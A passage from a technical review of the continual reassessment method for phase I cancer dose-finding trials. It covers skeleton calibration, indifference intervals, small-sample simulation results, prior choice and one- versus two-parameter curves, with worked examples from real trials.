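Since the CRM cannot guarantee the MTD for most of these curves, designers aim for a weaker guarantee. Cheung and Chappell's indifference interval is a range of toxicity rates, theta − delta to theta + delta, such that from some point on every patient receives a dose whose true toxicity rate is in that range. The guarantee is stronger when delta is smaller. O'Quigley and Conaway consider it in many ways more realistic to accept a range of toxicity rates than to insist on a single correct dose.

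The width of the band follows from the boundaries between recommended doses, where the model's estimates for two neighbouring doses are equally far from the target. These two estimates are the limits on how wrong a trial can be if it settles on either dose because it failed to move to the other. For the five-dose skeleton and a 30% target they are:

| Neighbouring doses | Exponent at the boundary | Estimate for the lower dose | Estimate for the higher dose |
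|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.459 | 25% | 35% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.628 | 24% | 36% |
| 3 and 4 | 1.000 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.866 | 7% | 53% |

The band between doses 4 and 5 is much wider than the others because the skeleton jumps from 0.40 to 0.80. Suppose that dose 4 has a true toxicity of exactly 30%, which makes it the MTD, and dose 5 has a true toxicity of 50%. If a trial has treated most of its patients at dose 5, the fitted exponent is close to

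ln 0.50 / ln 0.80 = 3.11.

This is above 2.866, so the model recommends dose 5. With this exponent, it estimates the toxicity of dose 4 at 0.40^3.11, or about 6%. Dose 4 appears to be 24 points from the target and dose 5 only 20, so the trial stays at dose 5. Half of the patients have a DLT there, although dose 4 has exactly the target toxicity.

The model also recommends dose 4 when fitted to data from dose 4 alone. The fitted exponent is ln 0.30 / ln 0.40 = 1.31, which gives an estimated DLT rate of 75% at dose 5. As under truth B, early results determine which of the two doses the trial ends at, but the mistake is much larger here. A trial that has treated nearly all its patients at dose 5 moves down only if the observed DLT rate there rises above about 53%.

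With this skeleton, the model would recommend dose 4 from results at dose 4 alone, and dose 5 from results at dose 5 alone, whenever the true toxicity of dose 4 is between 7 and 40% and that of dose 5 is below 53%. This probably explains a good part of the 56.3% of random curves on which several doses would be recommended from their own results. A different skeleton would have given a different percentage.

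Wages and Petroni give two examples of unreasonable skeletons for a target of 20%. The first is 0.12, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.36. At the boundary between doses 2 and 3, the model puts them only half a percentage point either side of the target, so a tiny change in the exponent switches the recommendation between them. The second is 0.01, 0.20, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, which gives dose 2 a band from about 0.01% to 35%. If dose 2's true toxicity is anywhere in that band, results at dose 2 lead the model to recommend it again, so a trial could stay there even if the drug caused almost no side effects. Statisticians can check a skeleton in advance with free software, such as the function that R Documentation's *Model Sensitivity in the CRM* describes.

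### Choosing the skeleton to fit the interval

Lee and Cheung reversed the calculation in 2009. The designer first chooses delta and then calculates a skeleton that has the same band at every boundary. If b is the exponent at the boundary between doses i − 1 and i, the skeleton has to satisfy

p_(i−1)^b = theta − delta and p_i^b = theta + delta.

Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing the first by the second removes b:

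log p_(i−1) / log p_i = log(theta − delta) / log(theta + delta).

The right side is the same for every pair of doses, so one value of p_i determines all the others. For a target of 30% and a delta of 0.05, the right side is ln 0.25 / ln 0.35 = 1.32. If the designer sets p_3 to 0.30, then ln p_3 is −1.204. Multiplying ln p_3 by 1.32 gives −1.590 for ln p_2, so p_2 is 0.20. Dividing ln p_3 by 1.32 gives −0.912 for ln p_4, so p_4 is 0.40. One more step in each direction completes the skeleton of 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50.

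With maximum likelihood, the designer's choice of which dose to set to the target doesn't affect the recommended dose. *Selection of the initial design for the Two-Stage Continual Reassessment Method* (Jia, Ivanova and Lee, 2017) gives an example with a target of 25% and a delta of 0.05. The skeleton is 0.08, 0.16, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.46 if the designer guesses that dose 3 is the MTD, and 0.16, 0.25, 0.35, 0.46 and 0.56 if the designer guesses dose 2. Raising every number in the first skeleton to the power 0.75 gives the second. The fitted exponent makes up for this difference, so both skeletons lead to the same recommendation after the same results, and only the spacing the designer assumed can affect it.

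According to Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, Azriel also proved that Lee and Cheung's conditions guarantee convergence to the chosen interval, provided there is a dose inside it. Oron and Hoff note that in the long run the CRM then behaves very much like an interval design, even though only the CRM uses a curve.

The similarity is close enough to reuse the results from the random curves. With a calibrated skeleton, the trial can settle on a dose between the lowest and the highest exactly when that dose's true toxicity is inside the interval. The curves on which it can settle only on the MTD are therefore the same curves on which the interval design is certain to reach the MTD. With five doses and a delta of 0.05, these are 53.9% of the curves, about twice the 26.7% for the original skeleton. But the share of curves with no dose for the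 trial to settle on also rises, from 17.0% to 32.6%.

The three invented truths from the previous section show both effects:

| True toxicities of doses 1 to 5 | Doses inside 25 to 35% (delta 0.05) | Doses inside 18 to 42% (delta 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth A: 6, 15, 30, 50, 70% | Dose 3 | Dose 3 |
| Truth B: 6, 15, 30, 38, 55% | Dose 3 | Doses 3 and 4 |
| Truth C: 6, 12, 19, 45, 70% | None | Dose 3 |

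A delta of 0.05 solves the problem under truth B. Dose 4's toxicity of 38% is outside the interval, so a long trial would end at dose 3. Under truth C, the same delta makes the problem worse. The trial still alternates between doses 3 and 4, but the recommendation now changes at an exponent that puts toxicity at 25% for dose 3 and 35% for dose 4. The sum over doses from the previous section then balances when about 41% of patients receive dose 4, compared with 21% under the original skeleton. A delta of 0.12 would let the trial settle on dose 3 under truth C but bring back the problem under truth B. Cheung makes a similar point about steepness with a target of 20% and a delta of 0.06. On a shallow curve, the trial may end at the MTD or the dose below it, while on a steep curve only the MTD is inside the interval.

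### Why the smallest delta is not the best

In theory, designers could make delta as small as they liked. If some dose had exactly the target toxicity, a tiny delta would guarantee that a long enough trial found it. Cheung warns that the guarantee applies only to very long trials and that a small delta may not give good results in trials of ordinary length.

A small delta requires a skeleton with closely spaced probabilities. The model then assumes that the doses hardly differ in toxicity, so a slightly unexpected result at one dose can move the recommendation a long way. Suppose that ten patients have all received dose 3, and the target is 30%. Maximum likelihood gives these recommendations for the next patient:

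| Delta | Skeleton | 2 DLTs | 3 DLTs | 4 DLTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 | Dose 5 | Dose 3 | Dose 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | Dose 4 | Dose 3 | Dose 2 |
| 0.12 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.30, 0.54, 0.73 | Dose 3 | Dose 3 | Dose 3 |

If dose 3 has a true toxicity of 30%, the probability of exactly three DLTs among ten patients is only 27%. With a delta of 0.01, one DLT more or fewer would move the trial from the middle dose to one end of the range, unless the investigators had a rule against skipping doses. With a delta of 0.12, the trial stays at dose 3 after two, three or four DLTs, which together have a probability of 70%. However, the trial would also be slow to leave a dose whose true toxicity was 40%.

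Oron and Hoff describe a prostate cancer trial in which closely spaced probabilities led to a large jump in dose. The target was 30% and the skeleton was 0.07, 0.16, 0.30, 0.40, 0.46 and 0.53, so the bands at the three upper boundaries extended only 3 to 5 points either side of the target. The first six patients received dose 3 and had no DLTs. The next cohort received dose 6, the highest, and three of its first four patients had a DLT. The investigators stopped treating that cohort and moved down to dose 4, where five of six patients had a DLT. In total, half of the trial's 22 patients had one. A rule against skipping doses would have prevented the jump, but the investigators had not adopted one.

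Lee and Cheung therefore choose delta by simulation. For each candidate value, their algorithm calculates the skeleton, simulates trials under a set of true curves and records how often the trials choose the MTD. It then picks the delta with the highest average rate. They compared the resulting skeletons with ones that statisticians had found by trial and error for a lymphoma trial and a stroke trial. For the lymphoma trial, the average rate of choosing the MTD was 62.0% with the algorithm's skeleton and 61.5% with the statisticians'. For the stroke trial, the rates were 64.0% and 62.9%. The main benefit is that the designer no longer needs a long search for a skeleton.

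Jia and colleagues used a similar algorithm for maximum-likelihood trials with 25 to 40 patients and four to seven doses.

| Target toxicity rate | Best delta in simulations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| 33% | 0.05 to 0.07 |

The best delta was larger for higher targets and smaller for trials with more doses. These results suggest a delta of about 0.05 or 0.06 for a target of 30%, which was not tested.

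In each true curve in these simulations, one dose had exactly the target toxicity, all lower doses shared one lower rate, and all higher doses shared one higher rate. For a target of 25%, the other rates were about 14% and 40%. In a very long trial, any delta up to about 0.10, including 0.01, would therefore have led to the MTD. Values around 0.05 did best only because the trials were short. The simulations did not test a curve like truth C, where no dose is close to the target and a small delta does worst in the long run.

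In a Bayesian trial, the designer also has to choose the width of the prior on the exponent. Zhang, Braun and Taylor (2012), in *Adaptive prior variance calibration in the Bayesian continual reassessment method*, point out that the CRM can be sensitive to this choice when few patients take part. A very wide prior gives much of its probability to extreme exponents, which make either the lowest or the highest dose the MTD. The statistical plan for a rheumatoid arthritis trial, *TRAFIC*, deals with this by calculating a separate prior width for each delta, so that before the trial each of its five doses is about equally likely to be the MTD. For designs that track two outcomes at once, *Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes* likewise recommends fitting a prior to each skeleton before comparing the skeletons in simulations.

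## What a wrong curve does in a trial of 20 to 40 patients

Azriel's proof and the indifference interval describe where a trial ends up as the number of patients grows without limit. Most phase I trials stop at 20 to 40 patients. At that size, the recommended dose depends heavily on chance. A design that always follows its latest estimate can increase the effect of chance, because a few early results determine which doses later patients receive.

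### Why convergence is slow

Oron and Hoff point out that the error in the observed DLT rate at a dose shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. At a dose with a true toxicity of 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points after 10 patients and 7 after 40. If the model were correct, results from every dose would help to estimate the same exponent. When it is wrong, results from different doses fit different exponents, and the trial has to rely mainly on the observed rates at doses near the target.

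Under truth A from the earlier examples, a long trial is certain to end at dose 3. Suppose a trial has given every patient so far dose 3, whose true toxicity is 30%. The model keeps recommending that dose if the observed rate is between 20 and 36%. The chance that the rate is in this range is only 47% after 12 patients, and about 90% after 100. A small trial can therefore easily move away from the right dose, even when its skeleton suits the true curve.

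Oron and Hoff also describe a French trial in children in which a single result had a lasting effect. The investigators wanted a dose at which treatment failed in 10% of patients. They numbered the doses from the highest down, so that the failure rate rose from level 1 to level 6, and used a skeleton of 0.001, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70. The trial started at level 3, and treatment failed in the first patient. The model then recommended level 1 for each of the next ten patients, and treatment failed in none of them. It would not have moved to level 2 until 14 patients in a row had done well. This delay was partly due to the skeleton, since eight patients would have been enough if the value for level 1 had been 0.01 instead of 0.001.

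### Six curves and three designs

Oron and Hoff simulated trials with 32 patients, six doses and a target of 30%. Patients entered in 16 cohorts of two. The CRM used the power model with a skeleton of 0.05, 0.11, 0.22, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.78, and could move only one dose at a time. They compared it with an interval design, with an interval of 20 to 40%, and with an up-and-down rule. Under this rule, the next pair gets a higher dose if neither patient in the current pair has a DLT and a lower dose otherwise. Results from earlier pairs don't affect this decision, but the final recommendation uses every result.

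They ran 1,000 trials for each of six true curves, named after the statistical distributions that generated them. Each curve had a different MTD, with a toxicity close to 30%. The table gives the percentage of trials that selected the true MTD.

| Curve (MTD) | Condition that the curve meets | CRM, after 8 cohorts | CRM, after 16 | Interval design, after 16 | Up-and-down, after 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
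| Uniform (dose 1) | Strong | 50.2 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 |
| Gamma (dose 2) | Funnelling only | 36.6 | 47.4 | 53.2 | 51.2 |
| Normal (dose 3) | Strong | 57.8 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 63.0 |
| Lognormal (dose 4) | Funnelling only | 46.7 | 59.3 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| Weibull (dose 5) | Neither | 39.0 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 45.0 |
| Logistic (dose 6) | Neither | 26.0 | 29.3 | 48.5 | 54.6 |

Under the Logistic curve, doubling the number of patients raised the CRM's success rate by only 3.3 points, while the up-and-down rule's rose from 32.2% to 54.6%. This is probably because, with this skeleton, results at dose 5 lead the model to recommend dose 6 only if the toxicity rate observed at dose 5 is below about 17%. If the true rate was nearer 20%, treating more patients at dose 5 would only have reinforced the model's choice of that dose.

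The long-run conditions predict the other results less well. The CRM has no guarantee under the Weibull curve either, yet it did slightly better than the other two designs there. Under the Gamma curve it is certain to find the MTD eventually, but after 32 patients it had done worse than both. In trials this small, the location of the MTD and the choice of prior can matter as much as whether the curve funnels.

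### Changing only the prior

Oron and Hoff repeated the CRM simulations with the same skeleton and two other priors on the exponent. Each prior implies a probability, before the first patient is treated, that a given dose is the MTD. Prior A, used above, slightly favours the middle doses. Prior B, the default in a popular software package, gives more weight to high doses. Prior C strongly favours the lower half of the range. Each cell below gives the prior probability of the true MTD, followed by the percentage of 32-patient trials that selected it.

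| Curve (MTD) | Prior A | Prior B | Prior C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (dose 1) | 25%, 62.1 | 26%, 63.1 | 33%, 64.5 |
| Gamma (dose 2) | 14%, 47.4 | 10%, 45.9 | 22%, 54.0 |
| Normal (dose 3) | 20%, 67.5 | 15%, 66.0 | 25%, 72.6 |
| Lognormal (dose 4) | 22%, 59.3 | 18%, 55.4 | 16%, 56.4 |
| Weibull (dose 5) | 14%, 47.2 | 17%, 50.6 | 4%, 29.7 |
| Logistic (dose 6) | 5%, 29.3 | 15%, 41.0 | 0.2%, 7.2 |

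The prior had at least as much effect as the choice between the three designs. Prior C gave the best results under three of the curves but very poor results under the Logistic curve, because it had almost ruled out dose 6 in advance. The CRM's poor result under that curve in the first table was partly due to its prior. Prior B raised the success rate from 29.3% to 41.0%, still well below the up-and-down rule's 54.6%.

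### The order in which patients arrive

A high average can hide large differences between trials of the same drug. Under the Normal curve, where the model fits well and the strong condition holds, the CRM gave the MTD to an average of about 8.5 of the 15 cohorts after the first, and the most common number was 11. But in 14% of trials, two cohorts or fewer received the MTD, which is less than an equal split among the six doses would give. Under the Gamma curve, the most common number was zero. Those trials, about a fifth of the total, started at the MTD, left it after the first cohort and never returned. With the up-and-down rule, the usual number was five or six under every curve shown, and the vast majority of trials were within two of it.

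To find the cause, Oron and Hoff gave each simulated patient a threshold, the dose at which that patient would have a DLT. They fixed one set of 32 thresholds for each curve and ran 1,000 trials that differed only in the order of the patients. The number of cohorts at the MTD varied almost as much as when each trial had new patients, so most of the variation came from the order in which patients arrived.

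A wrong curve cannot be the main cause of this sensitivity to the order, because the interval design has no curve and was just as sensitive. Oron and Hoff blame the rule that every cohort must receive the dose that currently looks best. After a handful of patients, the estimates are still very imprecise, but one more cohort changes them too little to move the trial to another dose. This explanation is plausible, but they say they have no theoretical proof of it.

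A trial that stops changing doses has not necessarily found the MTD, though investigators may take it as a good sign. Oron and Hoff counted a trial as settled once five cohorts in a row had received the same dose. About half of the CRM trials had settled by the eighth cohort, and 80 to 90% by the twelfth. This was true under all six curves, including those under which the CRM often chose the wrong dose. Trials that settled early were no more likely to be at the MTD, and may even have been less likely. Stopping a trial when it settles would therefore use fewer patients without making the recommendation more reliable.

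Settling on one dose can also turn out well. In a sarcoma trial with a target of 30%, the first four patients had no DLTs at doses 1 and 2, and the remaining 23 all received dose 3. Seven of those 23 had a DLT, which is as close to 30% as 23 patients allow. Only the observed rate is reassuring, because a stuck trial would also have stayed at one dose.

Carlin, Zhong and Koopmeiners (2013), in *Discussion of “Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs”*, accept that the CRM can be "sticky" and call this an important drawback.

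### Results over many random curves

Oron and Hoff acknowledge that six curves are too few to rank designs, so they ran a second set of simulations with 2,000 random curves for trials with seven doses and another 2,000 for trials with four. Each trial had 25 patients, who entered one at a time, so the up-and-down rule now raised the dose only after two patients in a row had no DLT.

| Percentage of trials | CRM, 7 doses | Interval, 7 doses | Up-and-down, 7 doses | CRM, 4 doses | Interval, 4 doses | Up-and-down, 4 doses |
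|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected the MTD | 53.0 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| At least half of patients at the MTD | 43.3 | 39.9 | 11.9 | 71.0 | 73.1 | 36.3 |
| Fewer patients at the MTD than under an equal split | 29.4 | 29.4 | 13.7 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 4.3 |

The three designs performed almost equally well at selecting the MTD. The Logistic result above is therefore an example of how badly the CRM can do under one curve, and is weak evidence of how it does on average. The choice is between a design that often treats most patients at the MTD but fairly often treats almost none there, and one that rarely does either.

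These success rates are probably too high for real trials, because Oron and Hoff left out curves without a clear MTD. With seven doses, for example, exactly one dose had to have a toxicity rate between 22 and 38%. They advise investigators with about 20 patients and six or more doses not to expect better than even odds of finding the MTD with any design. The number of doses affected the success rate far more than the choice of design did.

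The skeleton did have a small effect with four doses, where the CRM came last. It rose from 0.40 at dose 3 to 0.80 at dose 4. Lowering the last value to 0.60 and narrowing the prior raised the share of correct selections by about 2 percentage points.

The up-and-down rule's good results may not hold for other targets. *A Monte Carlo simulation study comparing the up and down* covers the search for the anaesthetic dose that works in 90 or 95% of patients, with 25 doses to choose from. In its simulations, the CRM needed 20 to 60% fewer patients than two up-and-down designs.

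### A jump from dose 3 to dose 6

The prostate cancer trial from the previous section shows how a small sample, a wrong curve and a missing safety rule can combine. Its final count of DLTs was 3 of 12 patients at dose 3, 5 of 6 at dose 4 and 3 of 4 at dose 6, as reported in *Platelet-derived growth factor receptor inhibitor imatinib mesylate and docetaxel* (Mathew, Thall and colleagues, 2004).

Even if dose 3 had exactly the target toxicity of 30%, its first six patients would all avoid a DLT in about 12% of trials, as they did in this one before the jump. With the trial's closely spaced skeleton, the model recommends dose 6 once its estimate of dose 3's toxicity falls below about 13%. With the wider spacing that Oron and Hoff used in their simulations, an estimate of 13% would have led only to dose 4. The recommended jump was therefore so large because of the skeleton, and the investigators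 could follow it because the trial had no limit on step size.

If the trial had escalated by at most one dose level at a time, the second cohort would have received dose 4. If the patients at doses 3 and 4 had then had the same results as in the real trial, nobody would have received dose 6. That would have spared four patients that dose and prevented three DLTs, but 8 of the remaining 18 patients would still have had a DLT.

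The limit would not have corrected the model's final estimate either. Oron and Hoff recalculated it from the trial's data and got 43% toxicity for dose 3 and 28% for dose 2, so the model recommended dose 2, which no patient had received. Leaving out the four patients at dose 6 and using maximum likelihood gives 40% and 25%, so the recommendation is still dose 2. Yet only 25% of the patients at dose 3 had a DLT. The skeleton's values are too closely spaced to fit a rise from 25% at dose 3 to 83% at dose 4, so the DLTs at dose 4 raise the estimate for dose 3.

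The investigators recommended dose 3. According to the recalculation, the model had also favoured dose 2 for the last cohort, but those patients received dose 3. When Oron and Hoff asked the trial's statistician why, he couldn't remember. Overruling the model may well have been right, but 12 patients at dose 3 and none at dose 2 are not enough to tell.

### One trial under six skeletons

Rerunning a finished trial with other skeletons shows more directly how much the curve matters. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016), in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, did this for AZD3514, another prostate cancer drug, using results from 28 patients at five doses. They counted moderate or worse nausea or vomiting as a DLT. From the lowest dose to the highest, DLTs occurred in 0 of 6, 0 of 6, 1 of 6, 3 of 6 and 4 of 4 patients. They fed these results to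 the CRM in their original order, with two patients per dose until the first DLT. The rerun ended when the model recommended a dose that six patients had already received.

All six skeletons led to dose 3, the highest dose with a DLT rate below 33%. They needed 10 to 15 patients, compared with 18 for the 3+3 design. They differed mainly in how many patients received a dose above the MTD, which was none with one skeleton, two with another, and five with each of the other four. With those four, a fifth patient received dose 4 after two of the first four at that dose had a DLT. Raising every probability in one of the four by 10 percentage points reduced the number of patients above the MTD from five to none.

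All six analyses used the same patients in the same order, so their agreement on the MTD is limited evidence that the skeleton hardly matters. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models for dose-escalation phase 1 oncology*, later took the observed DLT rates as the true toxicities and simulated 1,000 new trials of at most 30 patients each, using a one-parameter logistic curve. They did the same for three other cancer drugs, and the results for two of them are shown beside those for AZD3514.

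| Skeleton | AZD3514 | AZD1208 | AZD1480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 71.7% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| Sigmoidal | 71.4% | 66.8% | 68.4% |
| Step-up | 57.6% | 88.9% | 60.1% |
| O'Quigley | 56.5% | 78.2% | 59.8% |
| Dose-linear | 36.4% | 98.5% | 60.4% |
| Aggressive | 34.8% | 88.3% | 51.0% |
| No skeleton (3+3 design) | 64.9% | 50.5% | 45.5% |

For AZD3514, the success rate now ranged from 34.8 to 71.7%, and four of the six skeletons did worse than the 3+3 design. The dose-linear skeleton ranked second to last for this drug but first for AZD1208.

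The idea of nominated doses explains one of the two worst results. The aggressive skeleton put doses 3 and 4 at 50% and 60%. If the model matches the true 17% at dose 3, it estimates dose 4 at 27%, below the 33% limit, and the trial moves up. If it matches the true 50% at dose 4, it estimates dose 3 at 39%, and the trial moves down past it to dose 2. Even a long trial would therefore not stay at dose 3. The dose-linear skeleton put the same doses at 25% and 50%. With that skeleton, results at either dose lead the model to dose 3, so it would work in a long trial, but only 36.4% of the short simulated trials selected dose 3.

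A skeleton that matches the true curve isn't necessarily the best choice either. When the true toxicities exactly matched the sigmoidal skeleton, that skeleton found the MTD in 33.2% of trials, compared with 50.3% for the conservative one. This can happen because the skeleton also determines how much each result changes the model's estimates. The MTD was hard for every design to find in that case, because the dose above it had a toxicity of 35%, only just over the limit.

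### Checking a finished trial

Investigators with only one completed trial can ask whether another model would have given the same answer. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, reanalysed several trials with a retrospective CRM. This method uses the observed results to estimate how the CRM would have assigned doses. In a trial of the drug lurtotecan, 30% of the patients received 3.7 mg/m², where two of six had a DLT. Another 30% received 4.0 mg/m², where three of six had one. The CRM would on average have given 49% of patients the lower dose and 21% the higher.

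O'Quigley and Zohar (2010), in *Retrospective robustness of the continual reassessment method*, use the same technique to vary the model itself. If a different curve or parameterisation would probably have changed the recommendation, they would not be confident in the MTD and would want more work on it. They concede that nobody can be certain whether it would have, because patients would have received different doses under another model, which would have produced different data. They also accept that the choice of curve and parameterisation is partly arbitrary and affects results in small trials, but not in large ones that meet Shen and O'Quigley's conditions.

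Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of Oncology Dose-Finding Trials Using the Modified Fragility Index*, propose a simpler check. They add imaginary patients at the chosen dose and count the fewest whose outcomes could change the MTD. In a trial of selumetinib in children, one added patient without a DLT was enough to change it. For MK-2206, the number ranged from 5 to 18, depending on the design used in the calculation. They suggest that a number above 3 or 5 might indicate a robust result.

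This check can miss a trial that is stuck at the wrong dose. Under truth B, dose 3 is the MTD, but the CRM can stay at dose 4. If all 30 patients in such a trial had received dose 4 and nine had a DLT, it would take six more patients, all with DLTs, to change the recommendation, so the wrong dose would count as robust by the suggested standard.

### The case that most skeletons perform alike

Defenders of the CRM can point to good average results. In the 2021 simulations by James and colleagues, five of the six skeletons had success rates of about 74 to 77% when averaged over the four real drugs, and the sixth had 68.5%. Lee and Cheung's algorithm improved on hand-picked skeletons by only about one percentage point. Oron and Hoff cite an earlier comparison in which the one-parameter CRM, averaged over random curves, came very close to matching an imaginary trial where the investigators know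 every patient's exact threshold. If that result holds, most of the CRM's errors come from having too few patients, and a better curve could not remove them.

Real trials also seem to have been reasonably safe. Cytel's *Bayesian Trial Designs are Safe, Efficient & Flexible*, a blog post from a company that sells trial software, summarises Iasonos and O'Quigley's review of 53 published CRM trials. On average, 18% of patients had a DLT, and 74% received a dose at or near the MTD. The 74% figure is weak evidence that the trials found the right dose, because nobody knows a real drug's true MTD and the reviewers had to use the one each trial chose.

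The averages also hide the cases that matter most for a single trial. One of the four drugs in the 2021 simulations caused no DLTs at the first four doses and DLTs in every patient at the fifth, so every skeleton found its MTD every time, which brought the skeletons' averages closer together. Across all eight true curves, four of them invented, the skeletons selected too high a dose in 14 to 31% of trials, compared with 5% for the 3+3 design. However, the 3+3 selected too low a dose in 37% of trials.

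Recent simulation studies have done little to measure how much the skeleton affects results. *Comparison Among Modified Continual Reassessment Methods with Different Dose Allocation Methods* (2025) notes that small samples make the CRM's performance depend on the skeleton, but tests its designs with only one skeleton. *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (2026), which deals with side effects that appear late, also uses the same skeleton for all its model-based designs and varies the true curve.

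*Using joint models in phase I dose-finding designs in oncology* (2025) instead searches a grid of skeletons and model settings for the combination with the highest geometric mean of success rates across several true curves. The geometric mean penalises a skeleton that fails badly under one curve. For the three drugs in the table above, the conservative and dose-linear skeletons have similar ordinary averages (66.5% and 65.1%), but their geometric means are 66.3% and 60.1%.

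## Whether a more flexible curve helps

In the CRM with a power model, the results of a trial can change only one parameter. A curve with two parameters can also become steeper or shallower, so it can fit a drug whose toxicity rises faster or more slowly than the skeleton assumes. Statisticians disagree about whether this helps in a small trial. Both sides discuss a cancer trial in which a one-parameter model recommended a higher dose after two patients in a row had DLTs.

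### Two DLTs and a recommendation to escalate

*Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials* (Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer, 2008) reports the trial, and Oron and Hoff go through it step by step. It had 15 doses and began with a power model. The first 16 patients received doses 1 to 4 and had no DLTs, and the model then recommended dose 12. The investigators agreed to skip from dose 4 to dose 7, where the next two patients both had DLTs. The model still recommended escalating to dose 9.

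The skeleton for the first ten doses and the results for each patient are in the slides of a talk, Iasonos and Wages (2020), *Impact of model complexity on adaptive dose-finding methods*. The model's target was 30%. The last two columns below are maximum-likelihood estimates from those data. The first of these columns uses the 18 patients (an exponent of 0.61). The second uses the whole trial (0.55), which includes nine more patients who received dose 6, two of whom had a DLT.

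| Dose | Skeleton | DLTs in first 18 patients | Estimate after 18 patients | Estimate after 27 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 of 3 | 6% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0 of 4 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 2% | 0 of 5 | 9% | 12% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0 of 4 | 11% | 13% |
| 5 | 3% | – | 12% | 14% |
| 6 | 4% | – | 14% | 17% |
| 7 | 5% | 2 of 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 8 | 10% | – | 25% | 28% |
| 9 | 17% | – | 34% | 38% |
| 10 | 30% | – | 48% | 52% |

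After 18 patients, the model estimated the toxicity of dose 7 at only 16%, although both patients there had a DLT. Doses 4 and 7 are almost equally toxic in the skeleton, so the model cannot estimate a high toxicity for dose 7 without also estimating a high toxicity for the doses just below it. An exponent that gives dose 7 a toxicity of 50% also gives dose 4 a toxicity of 43%. With that exponent, the chance that none of the 16 patients at doses 1 to 4 would have a DLT is about 1 in 3,000. The fitted curve therefore stays low at dose 7, which implies that the two DLTs there were mostly bad luck.

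The prior on the exponent contributed little to this result. Iasonos and Wages give a Bayesian estimate of 47% for dose 10 after 18 patients, almost the same as the 48% from maximum likelihood.

### Changing the model and the decision rule together

The investigators put the trial on hold while the statisticians revised the design. They replaced the power model with a two-parameter logistic curve. In a common form of that curve, the toxicity R at dose d satisfies

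ln(R / (1 − R)) = ln α + β × ln(d / d_ref),

where d_ref is a reference dose, α sets the odds of a DLT at that dose, and β sets how steeply the odds rise. Dose 4 was 10 mg and dose 7 was 25 mg. If β is 3 and the toxicity at 25 mg is 50%, the toxicity at 10 mg is only 6%, and the chance of no DLTs in the first 16 patients is about 75%. A steep curve can therefore explain both the safe low doses and the two DLTs.

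The statisticians also changed the decision rule to penalise toxicity more heavily. The new design recommended dose 6. All the remaining patients received it, and it became the trial's MTD. Oron and Hoff note that the original one-parameter model would have chosen dose 8 even at the end, as the last column of the table shows.

Because the model and the rule changed together, the trial alone cannot show which of them led to dose 6. After 18 patients, no patient up to dose 4 had had a DLT and every patient at dose 7 had, so the steeper the logistic curve, the better it fitted. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no finite slope and leaves the toxicity of doses 5 and 6 undetermined. The choice of dose 6 at that point must have come from the prior and the new rule.

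By the end of the trial, the second parameter would have been enough. The maximum likelihood fit is still the steepest possible curve, but it now puts the toxicity risk at 22% for dose 6 and close to 100% for dose 7, so the ordinary rule of choosing the dose closest to 30% would also have led to dose 6.

Iasonos and Wages blame the skeleton. They rerun the trial with a one-parameter model that initially estimates toxicity at 30% for dose 1 and 80% for dose 7, so it recommends starting at dose 1. The rerun escalates much more sensibly at first but ends by recommending dose 7, where all four patients had a DLT. None of the ten patients at dose 6 had one, and a maximum-likelihood fit to these results estimates toxicity at 19% for dose 6 and 32% for dose 7. The new skeleton corrects the starting dose, but a one-parameter model still cannot fit such a sudden rise in toxicity.

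### Coherence

The recommendation to go from dose 7 to dose 9 was incoherent, in the sense of Cheung (2015), in *A Review of Dose Finding Methods and Theory*. A coherent design never raises the dose straight after a DLT and never lowers it straight after a patient without one. If x_i is the dose for patient i, and Y_i is 1 if that patient has a DLT and 0 otherwise, the first half of the requirement is

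P(x_i > x_(i−1) | Y_(i−1) = 1) = 0.

In a one-parameter model, a DLT raises the estimated toxicity of every dose, so it can never raise the recommended dose. The CRM is therefore coherent as long as patients receive the dose it recommends. In this trial, they received a lower dose than it recommended. The two DLTs lowered the recommendation from dose 12 to dose 9, which was still above the dose that the patients had received. Cheung notes that a two-stage design can have the same problem if its first stage escalates too slowly.

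A second parameter weakens this protection because a DLT can change the slope as well as the level. Suppose 2 of 20 patients at dose 1 and 4 of 20 at dose 2 have had DLTs, and the doses are equally spaced on the logarithmic scale. A two-parameter logistic curve fitted to these data gives a 36% risk of a DLT at dose 3. If one more patient receives dose 1 and has a DLT, the curve becomes flatter and the estimated risk at dose 3 falls to 27%. With a target of 25%, the additional DLT raises the recommended dose from 2 to 3.

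*Dose-escalation designs in oncology*, a reply to critics of the one-parameter CRM, gives a more extreme case. After a single patient had a DLT at the lowest of six doses, a two-parameter model recommended the highest dose. The reply concedes that such behaviour is "not common".

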